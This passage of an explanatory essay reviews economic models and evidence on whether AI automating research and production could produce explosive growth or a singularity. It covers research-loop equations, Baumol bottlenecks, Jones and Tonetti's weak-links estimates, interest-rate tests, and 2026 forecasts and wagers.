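The loop above has to build chips, power stations and robots. A faster one could run inside AI companies, where AI systems improve the software for the next generation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual model. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, and hold computing power C fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C·A, and the research equation becomes

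dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ > β. This condition is much stricter than before, because all the extra researchers have to come from better software. At the ratio of 0.32 for the US economy, progress would keep slowing down.

The estimates for AI research are higher. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three of its subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The scale effect is then 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches more than ten times its initial speed after about 17 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, though Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to stop the growth first.

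These numbers are fragile. The central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values at which progress fizzles. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, when the usual theory caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, the loop would sit almost exactly on the boundary. (A new fit would probably move β as well, so the ratio is more trustworthy than either number.)

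The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make the true ratio lower. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. If experiments need more computing power as models get larger, a fixed stock of chips could stop the loop even with plenty of AI researchers.

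*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each research sector can speed up progress in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Even this small share elsewhere matters because progress in other sectors can make up for diminishing returns in software. This is a simulated result, and it depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain.

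### Rising growth rates and infinite output

Growth rates can rise without limit without leading to a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes the two cases.

Automating production but not research gives the milder outcome. Suppose Y = A·K, but human researchers improve technology by a steady 1% a year. The growth rate of the machine stock, s·A, then doubles about every 70 years. It eventually exceeds any given rate, but output is finite at every date. If machines also do the research, technological progress depends on output and the singularity returns. The singularity doesn't require full automation of either activity, because the condition κ + λ/β > 1 can hold while people still do some of the work, if λ now measures how strongly research responds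 to machines alone.

Ord thinks the usual equations reach infinity too easily because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design and train a new AI system before it can help with the next one. If each round of this takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, however large the improvements. A singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero length quickly enough, for example by halving each time. Training runs can currently take three months or more, so this is a real obstacle to a singularity, but a much weaker one to explosive growth, which needs only a few years of very fast growth.

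*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys models of this kind. Their outcomes range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time. Much depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, and on whether machines can do both research and production. Explosive growth is therefore a fairly general result of assuming that machines can replace people, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

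### Epoch AI's review and later model

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They thought that if AI could do most or all tasks in the economy, explosive growth this century would be about as likely as not, and that probabilities below 20% were unreasonably low.

They also calculated what would happen if technology stood still and companies just built more AI workers. Growth would exceed 30% a year if an AI worker cost less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is again the share of output invested. From one estimate of the human brain's computing power and the price of chips in 2023, they put the cost at about $15,000. An investment rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, would then be enough. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, which is at the high end of the estimates, the economy would have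 to invest everything it produced. This growth becomes easier to reach as chips get cheaper, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which would make it harder.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop either. This supports their view that one country can't contain a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the leading countries all wanted to slow down. Large data centres are also easier to find than smuggled blueprints.

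They considered fundamental physical limits very unlikely to matter this century. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and the built-up area could grow nearly a hundredfold. Even if output could rise only a hundredfold, it could grow at 30% a year for about 18 years.

Slow capital accumulation is a more serious problem, because factories and power stations take time to build however much intelligent labour is available. The review notes that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so explosive growth would need to be only twice that peak. It concludes that this obstacle is unlikely to be decisive. The comparison may make explosive growth look easier than it is, since China could import machines and copy methods developed elsewhere. The world as a whole can't do that, although it would have AI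 workers to help with construction.

Epoch's GATE model (2025) adds a path from partial to full automation. Investment buys computing power, which expands the set of tasks that AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more computing power. Growth in the model can therefore speed up before AI can do every task. The model's timing depends heavily on how much computing power full automation is assumed to need, which nobody has measured. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites this kind of modelling as support for the view that very rapid GWP growth is plausible.

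Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, brought these ideas to a wider public in 2021 with the "Most Important Century" series of blog posts. Instead of using growth equations, he described AI systems that automate scientific and technological research, in such numbers that decades of progress arrive within years. He also argued that even today's growth of about 2% a year can't continue indefinitely, because in about 8,200 years the economy would be larger than today's by a factor exceeding the number of atoms in the galaxy. This argument doesn't show that growth will speed up before it slows.

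### Signs of a loop within AI research

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of the work on its own successors. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models. The rise within a few months is more striking than the level. If AI took over 26% of the existing work and people moved to the rest, the work as a whole could go only about 35% faster.

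A second sign is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. According to figures from the evaluation group METR that Chan and colleagues cite, this length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 about every three months. If the faster pace continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months. Unlike a share of work done, the shorter doubling time is evidence that AI progress has sped up. But it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI systems doing research, rather than from better human ideas or more resources.

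Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop could sustain itself without more people or chips. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return on research effort, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to more efficient software. They set the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched, based partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, was 9%. Because the figure has been rising, they don't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining in the near future.

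Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes training cheaper, so this work is easier to automate than nursing or construction. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply while most other work changes slowly. Better models also bring an AI company more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data for the next model. This financial loop doesn't require a boom in GWP, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it is already happening.

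## Bottlenecks, and what output data and interest rates show

An economy can grow slowly even when one part of it is progressing fast. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, and his explanation is now the basis of the main objection to forecasts of explosive growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

Suppose the price of computing halves and people respond by buying 50% more of it. They then spend 25% less on computing, and more of their money goes to services like haircuts, which take as long as ever. Barbers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so haircuts also become relatively more expensive. If this continues, such services take up nearly all spending, and the economy's growth rate falls towards the rate at which their productivity grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

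Nordhaus (2017) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that growth can instead speed up if people respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on computing, because the fast sector then comes to dominate the economy. The slow sector eventually determines the growth rate if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, and the fast sector does if σ is above 1.

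Nordhaus checked this against US spending on 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests that σ is below 1. So far, Baumol's cost disease has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### What free tasks would add

The same logic applies to the tasks that go into production. Suppose machines begin to do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and that these tasks account for a share s of spending today. Output then rises by a factor of

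(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The formula follows from writing Y^((σ−1)/σ) as a sum with one term for each group of tasks. Each term's share of the sum equals its group's share of spending. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the free tasks' term goes to zero as their output goes to infinity. That leaves 1 − s of the original sum, and solving for Y gives the formula.

With σ = 0.5, tasks combine like the legs of a journey. If the legs that took half the travel time became instant, you could make the trip only twice as often.

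| Share of spending made free | Output with σ = 0.3 | Output with σ = 0.5 | Output with σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ×1.01 | ×1.02 | ×1.06 |
| 50% | ×1.3 | ×2 | ×8 |
| 90% | ×2.7 | ×10 | ×1,000 |
| 99% | ×7.2 | ×100 | ×1,000,000 |

Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies many models of automated research, and Christopher Tonetti apply this formula to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% even with σ = 0.5. They estimate that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of that work free would raise output by less than a fifth.

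These figures are one-off gains, so they don't by themselves cap the growth rate. With σ = 0.5, making 99% of today's spending free over 15 years would mean average growth of about 36% a year. But most of the gain comes at the end, since going from 98% to 99% doubles output. In the formula, displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of up to 1/(1 − s). Making half of all tasks free would then raise output fourfold with σ = 0.5, the figure Davidson gave in his exchange with Benjamin Jones.

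### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". To measure how much weak links had held back past growth, they needed to know what share of tasks machines performed at each date, which no official statistic records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far these had been automated in each decade. For US private business as a whole, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

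In their accounting, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. In every sector they studied, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because better machines for the tasks already automated would soon have stopped helping.

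The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If tasks were automated at half the rate it reported, the machines' yearly advantage in private business might be as little as 0.1 points instead of 3.6.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model twice, first assuming that machines improve at the rate they have across private business, then assuming that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

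| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite just before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

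Even the fastest scenario takes more than three decades to reach a singularity, because growth explodes only when the last bottleneck tasks are automated. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks.

The slower scenario is also very close to a threshold. Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the version of the model where human tasks dwindle towards zero without quite vanishing, growth eventually explodes if

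[0.5 + x/(1 − σ)] / 3

is greater than 1. Here 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity and 3 is the initial growth of total output. With σ = 0.3, the threshold is an x of about 1.75. The figure for private business is 1.7, and for computers it is about 4. A slightly faster pace of automation than the historical one would therefore be enough for an eventual explosion, even with strong bottlenecks, though it could take a very long time to arrive.

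### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Critics of these simulations mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute the pace. Coey's reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have a strong incentive to aim research at their bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that companies could expand by investing in AI, and no loop in which AI improves itself. Coey concedes that listing these omissions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

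"Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth" (July 2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses has 13% in the fastest scenario. The post attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti give wiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten as examples of work likely to need people for decades.

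The point about labour is right, because an economy can build more machines, but energy, land and minerals can also be bottlenecks, and σ still determines how much they matter. The post forecasts that energy will limit growth after 2030. It also forecasts when capable robots will arrive, but Jones and Tonetti's data stop by 2023, too early to test that date.

### Nordhaus's tests and the latest output data

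In 2017 Nordhaus asked what national statistics would look like if computers were on their way to replacing labour. In a simulation with σ = 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's working definition of a singularity, when about 80% of income goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus used this analysis to identify six signs to look for in US data.

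| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | No; 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its 1950s peak |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes; on trend to reach 80% around 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes; more than a century from 80% |
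| Productivity outside the IT industry is surging because official figures miss gains in IT | No |

The indicators have since moved in different directions. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. This rise of about 0.4 points a year is close to the trend Nordhaus projected, and would bring the share to 80% around 2120. But computers' share of income, which had risen to 4.3% by 2000, has fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that businesses spend less of their income on it despite using far more, as Baumol's argument implies. Recent estimates of σ between capital and labour are also mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

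These tests are better evidence that an acceleration hasn't started than that none is coming, because extending a straight line through past data can't predict a change of pace. Nordhaus also treats an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1 as necessary for a singularity, but Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches a singularity with σ = 0.3 between tasks, because machines eventually perform all the tasks.

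So far AI has added to GDP mostly through spending on building it. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a Business Today figure that AI-related investment added 1.39 percentage points to growth over the year to September. This figure covers spending on things like chips and data centres and excludes what people produce with them.

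Large gains from AI on one task can also lead to much smaller gains in the finished product. Suppose that writing code is a little over a third of the cost of a software release, and that design, testing and review don't speed up at all. With σ = 0.5, nearly tripling the output of code would raise releases by only about 30%. Even with unlimited code, releases could rise by at most about 55% unless AI sped up the other work too.

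### What interest rates would show

Bond markets offer a test of what investors expect, without the wait for output data. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues examined, real rates had never gone above 5%. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Low rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction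 soon.

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain, and the test is much weaker if they aren't. A bond pays the same amount in every future, but investors value the money most in futures where they are still relatively poor, so those futures largely determine the bond's price. With the same ρ and γ, a 10% chance of a decade of 30% growth, with 2% growth otherwise, raises the ten-year real rate only from 3% to about 4%. A 50% chance raises it to about 9%. Real rates below 5% are therefore easily compatible with investors seeing a 10% chance of explosive growth, but hard to reconcile with a 50% chance.

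The formula also describes a typical saver. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, most people's consumption might grow slowly, and workers who feared for their wages might save more, which would lower rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up, so a rise in rates wouldn't show that investors expected explosive growth.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct reaction in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which studies US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard formula, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. There were few releases to study, and other news also moved yields in those weeks, but if investors had started to expect explosive growth, yields should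 have risen.

### The forecasts and wagers of 2026

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, develop three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) are more cautious, answering "Probably not" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public answered similar questions in a survey involving the Forecasting Research Institute.

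| Forecast or scenario | Period | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | Less than half a point faster than without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | About twice the normal rate |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | 15% a year |
| Moll and Imas | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline |
| Median answer in each of the five groups | Around 2030 | 2.5% a year |

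In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The gain is 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 1.6% in the modest one. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, and some reviewers thought the extreme case was a thought experiment. But the model leaves out advances in robotics and gives AI only a small effect on research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

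Charles Jones helped write both this paper and the one on weak links. Growth reaches 15% in 2030 in one and 2.5% in 2075 in the other, although both assume a σ of 0.5 or less. They differ mainly in how much work AI takes over and how soon. This supports the critics' view that the pace of automation matters more than the exact strength of the bottlenecks.

Moll and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep exploding and still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest starting from how much richer people will be. Doubling income in 15 years, which would be an enormous change, takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while 16.6% a year would make people ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

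- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what it automates, instead of on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Firms invest enough, and someone buys the extra output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The list is useful, but its last condition isn't necessary, at least for a few years of fast growth. Korinek and colleagues get 15% growth in their extreme scenario with almost no contribution from research.

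In another Forecasting Research Institute result, roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has talked of growth of 10–15% a year. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that technologists and economists stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that they differ less about AI than in their starting beliefs.

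*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager made on 15–16 August between Moll and Andrew Ho on one side and Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill on the other. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems don't count as people. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 in total against $240,000, so they break even on average if their chance of winning is 20%. By November, EconoTimes was reporting larger stakes for Moll, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Hanson expects a much faster growth mode at some point in the next century, which is consistent with his bet because the wager covers only seven years.

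Each side's estimate of the chance may differ from the 20% implied by the odds. Those betting on fast growth should think it higher, and by some margin if they want the money for themselves, because they would be paid when they were probably already richer. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager with the same four-to-one odds, but for a bigger jump over a longer period. Matthew Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043.

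### How long an acceleration could go unnoticed

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how soon anyone could tell an accelerating loop in AI research from steady exponential progress. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement to AI software as it arrives, and who knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next. The observer must distinguish the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Under the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, how long this takes depends mainly on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

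| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Many small improvements provide more evidence than a few large ones, because the random gaps between them average out. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the model. Real observers would usually do worse with the same records, since they don't see every improvement and don't know the exact starting pace.

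A gradual acceleration would take far longer to show up in GDP. The US growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 was revised from 1.5% to 2.2%, a larger change than the whole rise in growth over fifty years in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario. If growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year, distinguishing that scenario's upward trend from chance would take roughly 120 years of annual data. Their computer-industry scenario would stand out within a few years, because growth would start at about twice its usual rate. A jump to 15% growth would be obvious almost at once, although GDP might show no sign of it beforehand.
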